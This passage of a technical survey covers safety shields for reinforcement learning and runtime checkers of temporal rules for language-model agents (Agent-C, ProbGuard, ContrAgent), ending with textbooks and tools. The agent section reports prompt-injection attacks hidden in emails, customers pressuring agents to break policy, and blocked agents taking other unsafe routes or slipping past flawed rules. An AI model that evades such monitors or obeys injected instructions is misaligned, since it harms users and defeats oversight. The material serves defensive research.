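For the corridor, step 4 removes the state in which the robot is moving through an occupied corridor, because a collision may follow that the robot can no longer prevent. Both door states remain, since the robot can wait there. The shield therefore always permits waiting at the door but permits going only when the corridor is clear. The formula refers only to collisions, but the shield intervenes a step before one could happen. Similarly, in an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

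The shield restricts the agent only as much as the formula and the abstraction require, and it doesn't depend on how the agent learns. The abstraction can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as which parcel the robot is carrying.

### Filtering actions or correcting them

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

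Post-posed and preemptive shields can teach the agent different things. Suppose the robot chooses "go" at an occupied door and a post-posed shield makes it wait instead. If the learning algorithm records the result under "go", the robot learns that going at an occupied door is harmless. With a preemptive shield, the robot never tries the action and learns nothing about it. Either way, removing the shield after training would be dangerous, and Alshiekh and colleagues intend it to stay in place during deployment.

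### Relative and absolute limits on risk

In the PRISM model of the corridor, going causes a collision with probability 0.01 even when the corridor is clear, because someone may walk in after the robot has set off. The game leaves out probabilities and lets the environment choose any possible collision, so a shield built from it permits only waiting.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. They define the risk of an action as the lowest probability of an eventual violation after it, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. With a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits an action *a* if

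δ · risk(*a*) ≤ the lowest risk of any available action

If the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 0.04. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because it always permits the safest action. A fixed limit might leave the agent with no permitted action in states where every action is dangerous. They tested the method on PAC-MAN and on warehouse robots, where the part of the model relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

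The next table compares three shields for the corridor, including one with an absolute limit of 0.05 on the risk of each action.

| Corridor | Action | Risk | Game-based shield | Relative limit, any δ > 0 | Absolute limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | wait | 0 | permits | permits | permits |
| Clear | go | 0.01 | blocks | blocks | permits |
| Occupied | wait | 0 | permits | permits | permits |
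| Occupied | go | 0.2 | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The relative limit fails here because the lowest risk is zero, and no multiple of zero reaches 0.01. The robot waits forever.

The absolute limit lets the robot work but doesn't bound the total risk. If the robot returns to the door after each delivery, ten trips through a clear corridor carry a collision probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, and a hundred trips carry about 0.63. The shield computes a risk of only 0.01 for each trip because it uses the safest possible later behavior in the calculation, which here means making no more trips. The limit resembles the PCTL formula that bounds the failure probability of each request but not of the whole shift.

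### A limit for the whole run

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that keep the probability of a violation during the whole run within a limit. Ideally, such a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Game-based shields achieve both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model for which no shield can do both.

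A version of their example shows why. Suppose a robot is randomly assigned to the east or the west corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe detour and a shortcut with a collision probability of 0.1, and the limit on the overall collision probability is 0.05. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one corridor meets the limit exactly, but one that would take it in both has a collision probability of 0.1. When the robot chooses the shortcut in the east, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the west. A shield that permits both shortcuts therefore allows an unsafe policy, while one that blocks either shortcut interferes with a safe policy.

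Heck and colleagues therefore define two shields that each give up part of the ideal. The *optimistic* shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the current run, weighted by the probability of reaching each decision, and assumes that the agent takes no extra risk on other possible runs. The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent takes as much risk as possible on those runs, so it permits a risky action only after enough cautious ones.

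Suppose a shift offers ten trips through a clear corridor, the robot can accept or decline each, and the limit on collision probability for the shift is 0.05. The optimistic shield permits the first five trips, whose combined probability is 0.049, and then blocks the rest. The pessimistic shield blocks the first five and permits the last five.

Now suppose a coin toss before the shift decides which of two identical corridors the robot will use. Each corridor has a probability of 0.5, so the optimistic shield counts half the risk and permits all ten trips in either corridor. The true collision probability is 0.096, almost twice the limit. The pessimistic shield permits no trips, although five in either corridor would be safe.

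To do better without losing the guarantee, Heck and colleagues look for *saturated* shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. They prove that one always exists but have no algorithm guaranteed to produce one in finite time. Their *online* shield approaches one gradually. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it goes through the choices it blocked and permits a choice if even the worst policy then allowed would still meet the limit. They prove that updating after every step instead can let unsafe policies through, even though each successive shield is safe on its own.

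The shields were tested on small grid worlds and a power management problem. The table shows results for agents that maximize reward and ignore safety. The first number is the probability of reaching a bad state, and the percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive shield permits actions whose risk exceeds the lowest risk by at most a fixed amount.

| Environment and limit | No shield | Only the safest actions | Additive shield | Online shield |
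|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% |
| Small drone map, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
| Large drone map, 0.05 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0, 16% | 0.050, 25% |

In all four rows, the additive shield blocked either nothing or every risky action. The relative shield of Jansen and colleagues permitted no risky action in any of these environments because, as at the corridor door, the lowest risk was zero. The online shield isn't always the best choice. When an agent chose at random on the small drone map with a limit of 0.2, the online shield allowed 72 percent of choices, no more than the strictest shield. The additive shield allowed 84 percent and still met the limit, although it wasn't guaranteed to.

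The online shield handled at least 700 queries per second in these tests and needed less than 500 megabytes of additional memory. All these guarantees assume that the designer knows the MDP exactly.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also limit the risk of the whole run, but need only a set of possible probabilities for each action's outcomes. They give the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation it is still allowed. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the action and budgets only if the average budget, weighted by the worst probabilities in the set, doesn't exceed the current budget.

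In the example with two shortcuts, the robot starts with a budget of 0.05. It can assign 0.1 to the east and 0 to the west, which permits only the east shortcut. Because the robot commits to this split in advance, the shield no longer needs an assumption about what it would do in the other corridor. If the probability of being sent east is only known to be between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case average is 0.06, which exceeds the budget, so the shield rejects this split. The robot can still assign about 0.083 to the east and take the shortcut there with probability 0.83.

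Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts meets the limit, whichever probabilities in the sets are true. Under further conditions, including exact risk calculations, the best accepted policy also earns as much reward as the best safe policy. But a transition that never appeared in sampling may still be possible, so the designer must know in advance either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for every transition that can.

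In the experiments, the robust shields met the required safety level, but with too few samples the sets were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet it. Each safety measurement used 15 episodes in each of three training runs, 45 in total. Even if all 45 were safe, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the violation probability is below about 6.4 percent, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests.

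Those shields need data before training starts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent learns and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. They also assume that the possible transitions are known. Their shield permits an action if some continuation stays safe for the next *h* steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it permits the actions whose safety probability is within 0.01 of the best.

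This is an absolute limit that doesn't account for risks already taken, so it doesn't bound the risk of a whole episode. In an aircraft simulation, 8.3 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, and the shield relied mostly on its fallback rule. A very cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe, so in 5 percent of steps during training, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks.

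The choice of *h* had a large effect. In one environment, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, and the more rewarding road is dangerous. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes when *h* was 75 or less, the same as without a shield, and in none when *h* was 100 or more. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, raising *h* from 6 to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent but also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. Setting *h* too small is like mistakenly adding a deadline to the safety formula.

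Other shields don't need a transition model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines logical rules with noisy sensor readings to estimate the probability that each action is safe. It then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't block them. If the robot at an occupied door would go with probability 0.5, and going is safe with probability 0.8, the shield lowers the probability of going only to 0.44.

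Such a shield normally looks just one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends shielding to whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection, by learning from experience how likely each maneuver is to finish safely. On the larger of two maps, a learner whose shield learned these estimates during training had 87 percent fewer violations than the same learner without a shield. With estimates learned beforehand, it had almost none. In both cases, Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors noise-free.

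### Keeping liveness possible

All these shields enforce only safety, so they let the robot wait forever. A shield can also keep the agent out of states from which it cannot reach a liveness goal.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this with a restricted form of LTL called GR(1). A GR(1) formula is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the agent. Each side can contain conditions on the initial state, rules about single steps, and goals of the form GF *p*. The restriction reduces the time for computing a strategy from doubly exponential to polynomial. For the liveness goal GF *charging*, the shield would block a trip that leaves the robot unable to reach its charger. But it would still let the robot stand beside the charger forever without docking,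 because the shield keeps the goal achievable but doesn't make the robot achieve it.

The shield's behavior is undefined once an assumption fails. In one example, a controller must run a mine's pump when the water is high but stop it when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule requires the pump to run and the other forbids it.

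Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor that detects such a failure and a program that repairs the specification. The program first weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened. If no strategy can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, it weakens the guarantees too. They prove that the repaired specification is realizable and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stricter than before.

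In the mine, the repair required pumping only when no methane was present. The table shows how often each controller satisfied the repaired guarantees after training under the original assumption.

| Controller | Success in training | Success when the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield enforcing both rules | 100% | 0% |
| Learner with the repairing shield | 100% | 100% |

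In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must never run out of oxygen, the researchers made oxygen run down faster than in the original model. Shields based on that model then succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, while the repairing shield always succeeded.

These results measure compliance with the weakened rules. In the mine, the water may now stay high for as long as the methane remains. This compromise is sensible, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the program weakens the less important rule. For a robot that must both deliver on time and keep out of occupied corridors, someone should decide beforehand which rule the program may weaken. The monitor also reacts only after an assumption has failed, when the first accident may already have happened.

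### What a wrong specification does to a shield

Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of their results depends only on the quality of the model. This is true of the computed probabilities. Whether people in the corridor are safe also depends on whether the formula rules out the harm and whether the labels are correct while the robot is running. A shield can enforce its specification perfectly in all four of these cases:

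| Mistake | What the shield permits | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing G: ¬(*person* ∧ *going*) | Every action | The robot may enter an occupied corridor |
| Label *collided* that is never true | Every action | The same, with a computed risk of 0 |
| Over-strong rule: G ¬*going* | Only waiting | The robot never delivers |
| Model without people who enter late | Going whenever the corridor is clear | Each trip has a risk of 0.01 that the model puts at 0 |

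As before, the formula without G constrains only the first step. Shielding can make this mistake more serious, because a shield lets the designer leave safety out of the reward and have it cover only performance. If the shield permits everything, nothing else discourages the robot from driving into people, and fast deliveries earn it more reward.

A label that is correct in the model can also be wrong at runtime. Suppose the PRISM model is accurate and the shield permits going only when the sensor detects nobody, but the sensor misses a person in 10 percent of readings, independently each time. A robot that starts at an occupied door and goes as soon as the shield permits will enter while the person is still there in about 27 percent of runs, because the sensor can miss the person at each step the robot waits. The robot's collision probability is about 0.061, which exceeds the shield's limit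 of 0.05. With a perfect sensor, it would be 0.01.

Over-strong rules are usually easier to notice, because the robot stops working. If the rule depends on something the robot can't control, such as the person leaving within five steps, the initial state lies outside the winning region and the program can't build a shield. But an over-strong rule can also be dangerous, even if it sounds cautious. Suppose the rule is "Whenever a person is in the corridor, the robot must not be moving at the next step." If somebody enters behind the robot, the shield makes it stop in the middle of the corridor, where it may block a hospital bed in an emergency.

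A hazard missing from the model is harder to find, particularly if the robot trains in a simulator built from the same model. Nobody walks in late in that simulator, so the shielded robot will have a perfect record there. Robust shields don't solve this problem, because a set of probabilities covers only the transitions included in the model.

The PRISM model with the missing command gives the robot no way to go at an occupied door, so the result depends on how the programmer wrote the shield. A shield that permits only actions the model shows to be safe is the better default, and here it will block the robot from going, which happens to be right. A shield that blocks only actions the model shows to be unsafe will let the robot go.

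The number of interventions doesn't show whether a shield is working. In the mine experiment by Georgescu and colleagues, one fixed shield replaced about 1 percent of the learner's actions and another about 40 percent, and both failed every time. A more informative test is to connect the shield to a reckless policy, such as one that always tries to go, and run it in a simulator that somebody else built from observations of the real corridor. A shield missing the G would let this policy drive into the first person it met. The simulator could also expose the missing late arrivals, if its builder had watched the corridor long enough to see one.

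## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that look up an order, send a payment or run a command. Software between the model and its tools can check each call before it runs, much as a shield checks a robot's action. The agent's labels have to come from the record of its calls and their results, rather than from sensors as a robot's do.

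### From tool calls to propositions

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) record each tool call as an event with four parts: the tool's name, its arguments, facts read from the tool's data just before the call, and the result. The trace is the sequence of these events. Many propositions are easy to compute from it, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an amount is below a limit, or whether a result contains an error message.

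Take the rule "never send a payment before the account is verified". Let *send* be true when the agent calls the payment tool, and *verified* when a verification call succeeds. The precedence pattern gives

¬*send* W *verified*

Now suppose the agent deals with two accounts:

| Position | Call | Result | True proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `verify_account(account="A")` | verified | *verified* |
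| 1 | `send_payment(account="B")` | sent | *send* |

The formula is true of this trace because *verified* is true at position 0 and the formula doesn't constrain later positions. But the agent has paid account B without verifying it. The propositions record that a verification and a payment happened, but not which accounts they concerned.

If there are only two accounts, the author can give each its own propositions and write (¬*send_A* W *verified_A*) ∧ (¬*send_B* W *verified_B*). The second half is false of the trace, as it should be. If the accounts aren't known in advance, the rule needs a variable that ranges over them. In the rule language of Kamath and colleagues, it could look like this:

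```
before(
  send_payment(account=a), True,
  f:verify_account(account=b), a == b && output(f) == "verified"
)
```

Every payment to an account *a* then needs an earlier, successful verification of the same account.

This mistake also occurs in practice. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, an agent correctly identified a customer and then tried to open someone else's order. AgentSpec, a rule-based guardrail from another group, allowed the call, although Kamath and colleagues had written its rules themselves.

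### When a proposition needs interpretation

The proposition "the user consented" doesn't correspond to any tool call. A program can search the user's messages for the word "yes", but it would accept "yes, but not from that account" and miss "go ahead". A second language model can judge from the conversation whether the user consented, but the proposition's truth value is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

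Kamath and colleagues use a third method. They give the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace. Their rule for canceling an order requires an earlier call to this tool with the same order number. Since the agent makes that call itself, the rule guarantees only that the agent recorded consent. An agent that misunderstood the user, or never asked, can satisfy it. Logging a click on a confirmation button that shows the exact action would be safer, because the agent can't produce that event.

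Even *send* can be unreliable. If the agent also has a tool for running arbitrary commands, it may be able to make a payment with a script while *send* stays false.

### Agent-C: checking calls during generation

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, enforces such rules as follows:

1. A developer writes the rules, and a program translates them into first-order logic.
2. The model generates a tool's name and arguments. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns an order.
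3. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and asks Z3, an automatic solver, whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
4. If so, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model can read at the next step.
6. When the model wants to finish, Agent-C checks whether the trace may end there.

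Step 6 is needed for rules such as "after opening a file, close it", because a later call could still satisfy them at any point in the run. If the agent stops with the file open, the run ends in an error state. The proof that runs comply with the rules covers only runs that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays customers who contact a shop or an airline. A run conforms if the agent follows the policy, and succeeds if the agent also completes the task.

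| Model and setting | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Success, unguarded | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

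They also wrote 17 tasks in which a customer tries to make the shop's agent break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of them when unguarded and in none with Agent-C.

If the scoring used the same rules that Agent-C enforces, perfect conformance follows from the design. The success rates are more informative, because blocking calls could easily have lowered them. In one case Kamath and colleagues describe, the model tried to open an order before identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then identified the customer and completed the task.

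With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard. When a model's developer doesn't expose token probabilities, Agent-C can't go back to the start of the rejected call and has to prompt the model again from the beginning. When Kamath and colleagues imposed this restriction on the smaller Qwen3-8B, its success rate in the shop fell from 42 to 37 percent and it produced 67 percent more output tokens.

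### ProbGuard: estimating the risk of a violation

Agent-C permits a call as long as the rules can still be satisfied, however unlikely that is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a violation is and intervenes before it happens. It was first posted in August 2025 as Pro2Guard.

One of their examples is a household agent that must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on:

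1. An expert chooses propositions, here *stove_on*, *in_kitchen* and *away_too_long*, and marks the unsafe combination.
2. A program collects runs of the agent and counts how often each combination follows each other one. These counts give the probabilities of a Markov chain. The program adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the data doesn't get probability 0.
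3. While the agent works, PRISM computes P=? [G ¬*unsafe*] from the current state.
4. If the result is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
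| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Under the strictest setting, at least 87 percent of runs ended safely but without completing the task. Only 41 percent of unguarded runs were unsafe, so the monitor must also have stopped many harmless ones. Warnings reduce task completion much less, but they rely on the model to change its plan.

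Wang and colleagues measured false alarms in a second experiment, on the driving system Apollo, which doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, though in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. At θ = 0.7, it gave the longest warning they report, 38.7 seconds, but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

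Each chain was learned from only 30 runs. By the paper's calculation, estimating a probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes at least 185 runs, and a stronger guarantee can take about 100,000. Neither figure accounts for a missing proposition. If the agent is more likely to forget the stove after a phone call, and no proposition records phone calls, the chain averages over situations with and without a call.

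The query also has no time limit. If an agent works indefinitely and the chain can reach the unsafe state from every state, the probability of staying safe forever is 0, however careful the agent is. A long-running agent therefore needs a bounded query, such as P=? [G≤100 ¬*unsafe*].

Computing the probability takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. ProbGuard can instead compute it in advance for every state, which cuts the delay to under 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

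### Contracts between an agent and its environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, which supervises LLM agents using contracts. A *contract* has two LTLf formulas, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For payments, the assumption might be that the verification service works, and the guarantee that the agent sends no payment before verification. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption, not a violation by the agent.

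A language model drafts the contracts from a fixed list of propositions, and the system translates each formula back into English for a person to review. Another program looks for contracts that contradict one another. At each proposed call, ContrAgent works out what remains of each formula and blocks the call if the remainder simplifies to *false*. It may recognize some violations late, because a remainder can be impossible to satisfy without simplifying to *false*. When ContrAgent blocks a call, the agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the missed step. At the end of the session, ContrAgent lists the agent's unmet obligations. It can also replay old logs against the same contracts.

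Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven fields. The rules forbid some of these tasks.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
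| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

SOPBench supplies its rules in a structured form that a program can compile, so this test avoids the difficult step of translating rules from ordinary prose. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio Labs' software.

Xiao and colleagues' other experiments used recorded runs. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. The contracts, without a detector for such text, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded across 22 models from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a block, and Xiao and colleagues count every blocked attack as having failed.

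An agent whose action is blocked may try a different one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result is very different from the gains reported for Agent-C. The review gives the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main findings. The figures for all three systems come from their own developers. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may break the rules more or less often without a guard.

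### Rates and rolling windows

These logics express order well but quantities poorly. One example is the rule "no more than three payments in any hour". LTL formulas refer to positions in the trace, not minutes. Even for a window of ten positions, the formula is long because it has to rule out all 84 ways that a payment now can be followed by three more in the next nine positions.

ContrAgent's propositions can refer to the number of calls in a session and to the time since an event, but its list includes no count of calls over a rolling window. A limit of three payments per session isn't equivalent to a rolling limit, because it allows three payments a minute apart in each of several sessions and forbids a fourth payment the next day if the session is still open.

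The usual solution is to have ordinary code count the payments in the last hour and set a proposition *over_limit*. The formula is then G ¬*over_limit*, and any mistake is likely to be in the counter. If the counter includes only completed payments and *over_limit* means "more than three", a fourth payment goes through. Two simultaneous calls may also both read the old count.

### Rules that agents follow but that are wrong

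An agent can fully follow a rule that doesn't match the policy. The shop in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The rule printed in their paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it would permit a refund to somebody else's gift card, though the refund tool may reject it.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set of rules from the shop's policy. With either these or the hand-written rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100 percent conformance and 42 percent success. They print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's details and call both correct. The hand-written version requires the agent to have identified that same customer, while the model's version requires only that an earlier identification succeeded. As printed, the model's version has the two-account flaw,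 which the benchmark scores did not reveal, but the listing breaks off before the final bracket, so the full rule may contain the missing condition.

Xiao and colleagues list a rule that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. Their printed formula is equivalent to ¬*send* W *confirm*, which has no term for the reading. It therefore accepts a trace in which the agent gets a confirmation, reads a malicious email, and then sends data to the attacker. The formula G(*read* → (¬*send* W *confirm*)) matches the description. They report that their rule rejected a violating trace and accepted a compliant one, but both formulas would pass that test if neither trace contains a confirmation before the reading.

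They also replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, and the contracts caught about 75 percent. Correcting the most influential proposition raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining quarter to unsafe behavior the rules don't cover.

Violation counts can also make an agent look worse than it is. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 did not complete any task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed between 19 and 59 percent of tasks in all four attempts with no violation, depending on the field. A total count doesn't distinguish paying the wrong account from sending a message at the wrong time.

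## Textbooks, courses and tools for learning to specify

Textbooks explain what temporal formulas mean and how checkers evaluate them. They give less practice in finding rules that are syntactically valid but wrong, such as the payment rule that ignored which account the agent had verified. Learners need to work with traces and tools to get that practice.

### Books and lecture courses

*Principles of Model Checking* by Baier and Katoen (2008) covers all the main logics discussed here except LTLf. Chapter 3 deals with safety, liveness and fairness, chapter 5 with LTL, chapter 6 with CTL and its relation to LTL, and chapter 10 with probabilistic systems, including PCTL and MDPs. Readers need to know some automata theory and be able to follow proofs, and chapter 10 also requires basic probability. The book uses □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X, and ∀ and ∃ for A and E. Someone who only wants to write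 specifications can read the definitions and examples and leave the algorithms for later.

Huth and Ryan's *Logic in Computer Science* (second edition, 2004) is a gentler introduction. It begins with propositional logic, and its third chapter teaches LTL and CTL along with NuSMV, a model checker that students can run as they read. It doesn't cover probabilistic logics.

Katoen's course at RWTH Aachen, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, is more mathematical. The 2018 slides treat reachability in Markov chains before PCTL. One example in Katoen's lecture on PCTL shows how much of the checking a learner can do by hand. Its device has the same probabilities as the message-sending one described earlier: 0.98 for success, 0.01 for failure and 0.01 for another try. It moves from *start* to *try*, returns to *start* after a failure and stays where it is after a success. The formula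 is

P≥0.9 [X (¬*try* ∨ *success*)]

For each state, the learner adds the probabilities of moving to a state where the part in parentheses is true. The sum is 0 for *start*, 0.99 for *try*, and 1 for the other two states, so the formula is true everywhere except in *start*. An until with a bound of *n* steps takes *n* rounds of similar arithmetic, and an unbounded until requires searching a graph and solving a system of linear equations.

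PRISM's website has slides from a university course by Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, and from shorter summer schools. They cover much of the same theory and also introduce PRISM's modeling language, so they suit people who want to check their own model soon.

### Which tool to use

| Tool | Main use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | Comparing, simplifying and translating LTL formulas | Doesn't compute probabilities |
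| SPIN | Checking LTL on programs that run in parallel | No CTL or probabilities |
| nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV | Checking LTL and CTL | No probabilities; free only for non-commercial use |
| Forge | Teaching people to model systems | Searches for traces only up to a set length, so a longer counterexample can escape it |
| PRISM | Building, simulating and checking probabilistic models | Large models can exhaust its memory |
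| Storm | Checking probabilistic models from the command line or Python | No graphical interface for beginners |

Three of these tools had new releases in 2026: PRISM 4.11 on October 9, Spot 2.16 on September 3, and Storm 1.13.0 on May 16. PRISM 4.11 adds example traces for some non-probabilistic queries, which helps learners see why a property holds or fails. Spot 2.16 adds a program that lists traces an automaton accepts. It also fixes a bug that could make Spot report an unrealizable specification as realizable when one option was used, which is a good reason to update. Readers who plan to rely on SPIN, nuXmv or Forge may want to check that tool's recent releases too.

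Beginners can use Spot's web app without installing anything. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes how students can compare two formulas and get a trace that satisfies only one of them. One example shows the effect of leaving out parentheses. A delivery robot version of this example would compare G(*request* → F *delivered*) with G *request* → F *delivered*. In Spot, the second formula means "if there is a request at every step, the robot eventually delivers". A trace with no request at the first step, a request at the second and no deliveries satisfies only this formula.

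The app can also test whether a formula is *stutter-invariant*, meaning that repeating a state, or removing a repetition, never changes whether the formula is true. The rule G(*person* → X ¬*going*) fails this test. Suppose the robot is moving while a person is in the corridor, and has stopped by the next step. That run satisfies the rule, but if the first state lasts two steps, the run violates it. An engineer who halves the length of a step can therefore make the robot violate the rule without changing how it drives. Formulas without X are always stutter-invariant, and some formulas with X are too. When a formula isn't, the app shows two traces that demonstrate the problem. As Duret-Lutz notes, most of Spot's new features are added for research, so teachers may have to request features they need.

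In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues present PICK, a program that gives learners alternative formulas to compare. A language model proposes formulas for an English requirement, and the program adds versions that contain known misconceptions. The user then classifies traces that one candidate accepts and another rejects. Participants with almost no knowledge of LTL classified a median of 8 to 13 traces, depending on the task. PICK can't return the right formula if it isn't among the candidates, but it reports a problem if the user's answers rule out all of them.

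### LTL Tutor

LTL Tutor is a free website that gives people practice with LTL and adapts to their mistakes. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, explain that it accompanies a course and doesn't replace one, so users should already know basic logic and have had some introduction to LTL. Some questions ask which formula matches an English sentence, and others whether a trace satisfies a formula. The tutor constructs a question about a sentence like this:

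1. Spot generates a random formula with at most four propositions. Operators related to the learner's recent mistakes are more likely to appear.
2. Fixed rules turn the formula into English.
3. Other rules alter the formula to produce wrong answers. Each of these *mutation rules* represents a known misconception.
4. If the learner picks a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace on which it differs from the right one.

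For example, one English sentence requires the headlight to be on, at that moment or later, whenever the engine is on. The right answer is G(*engine* → F *headlight*). Two of the mutation rules give these wrong answers:

| Misconception and rule | Wrong answer | Trace that separates it from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit G: replace G α with α | *engine* → F *headlight* | The engine is off at first and then on, and the headlight never comes on: satisfies only the wrong answer |
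| Implicit F: replace F α with α | G(*engine* → *headlight*) | The engine is on at the first step only, and the headlight at the second only: satisfies only the right answer |

Random changes would be less useful. Few people would choose G(*engine* ∧ F *headlight*), since the sentence doesn't contain "and", and if someone did, it would be hard to tell why. For questions about traces, the tutor uses the altered formulas to generate misleading traces. Learners can then step through a trace and see which parts of the formula are true at each position.

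A single wrong answer may be a slip, so the tutor waits until a learner has made at least five mistakes before it explains the most likely misconception. The explanation describes the mistaken belief, corrects it and gives an example.

The English can be clumsy. One formula becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", so a learner who understands LTL may still get a question wrong. Prasad and colleagues chose not to use a language model to improve the wording because it might introduce errors.

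Two of the printed mutation rules also can't produce a wrong answer, because each replaces a formula with an equivalent one. The rule for weak until replaces α U β with (α U β) ∧ F β, but α U β already requires β to become true. The other rule replaces ¬α U α with F α. Many people misread U as weak until, so teachers should include their own questions about that mistake.

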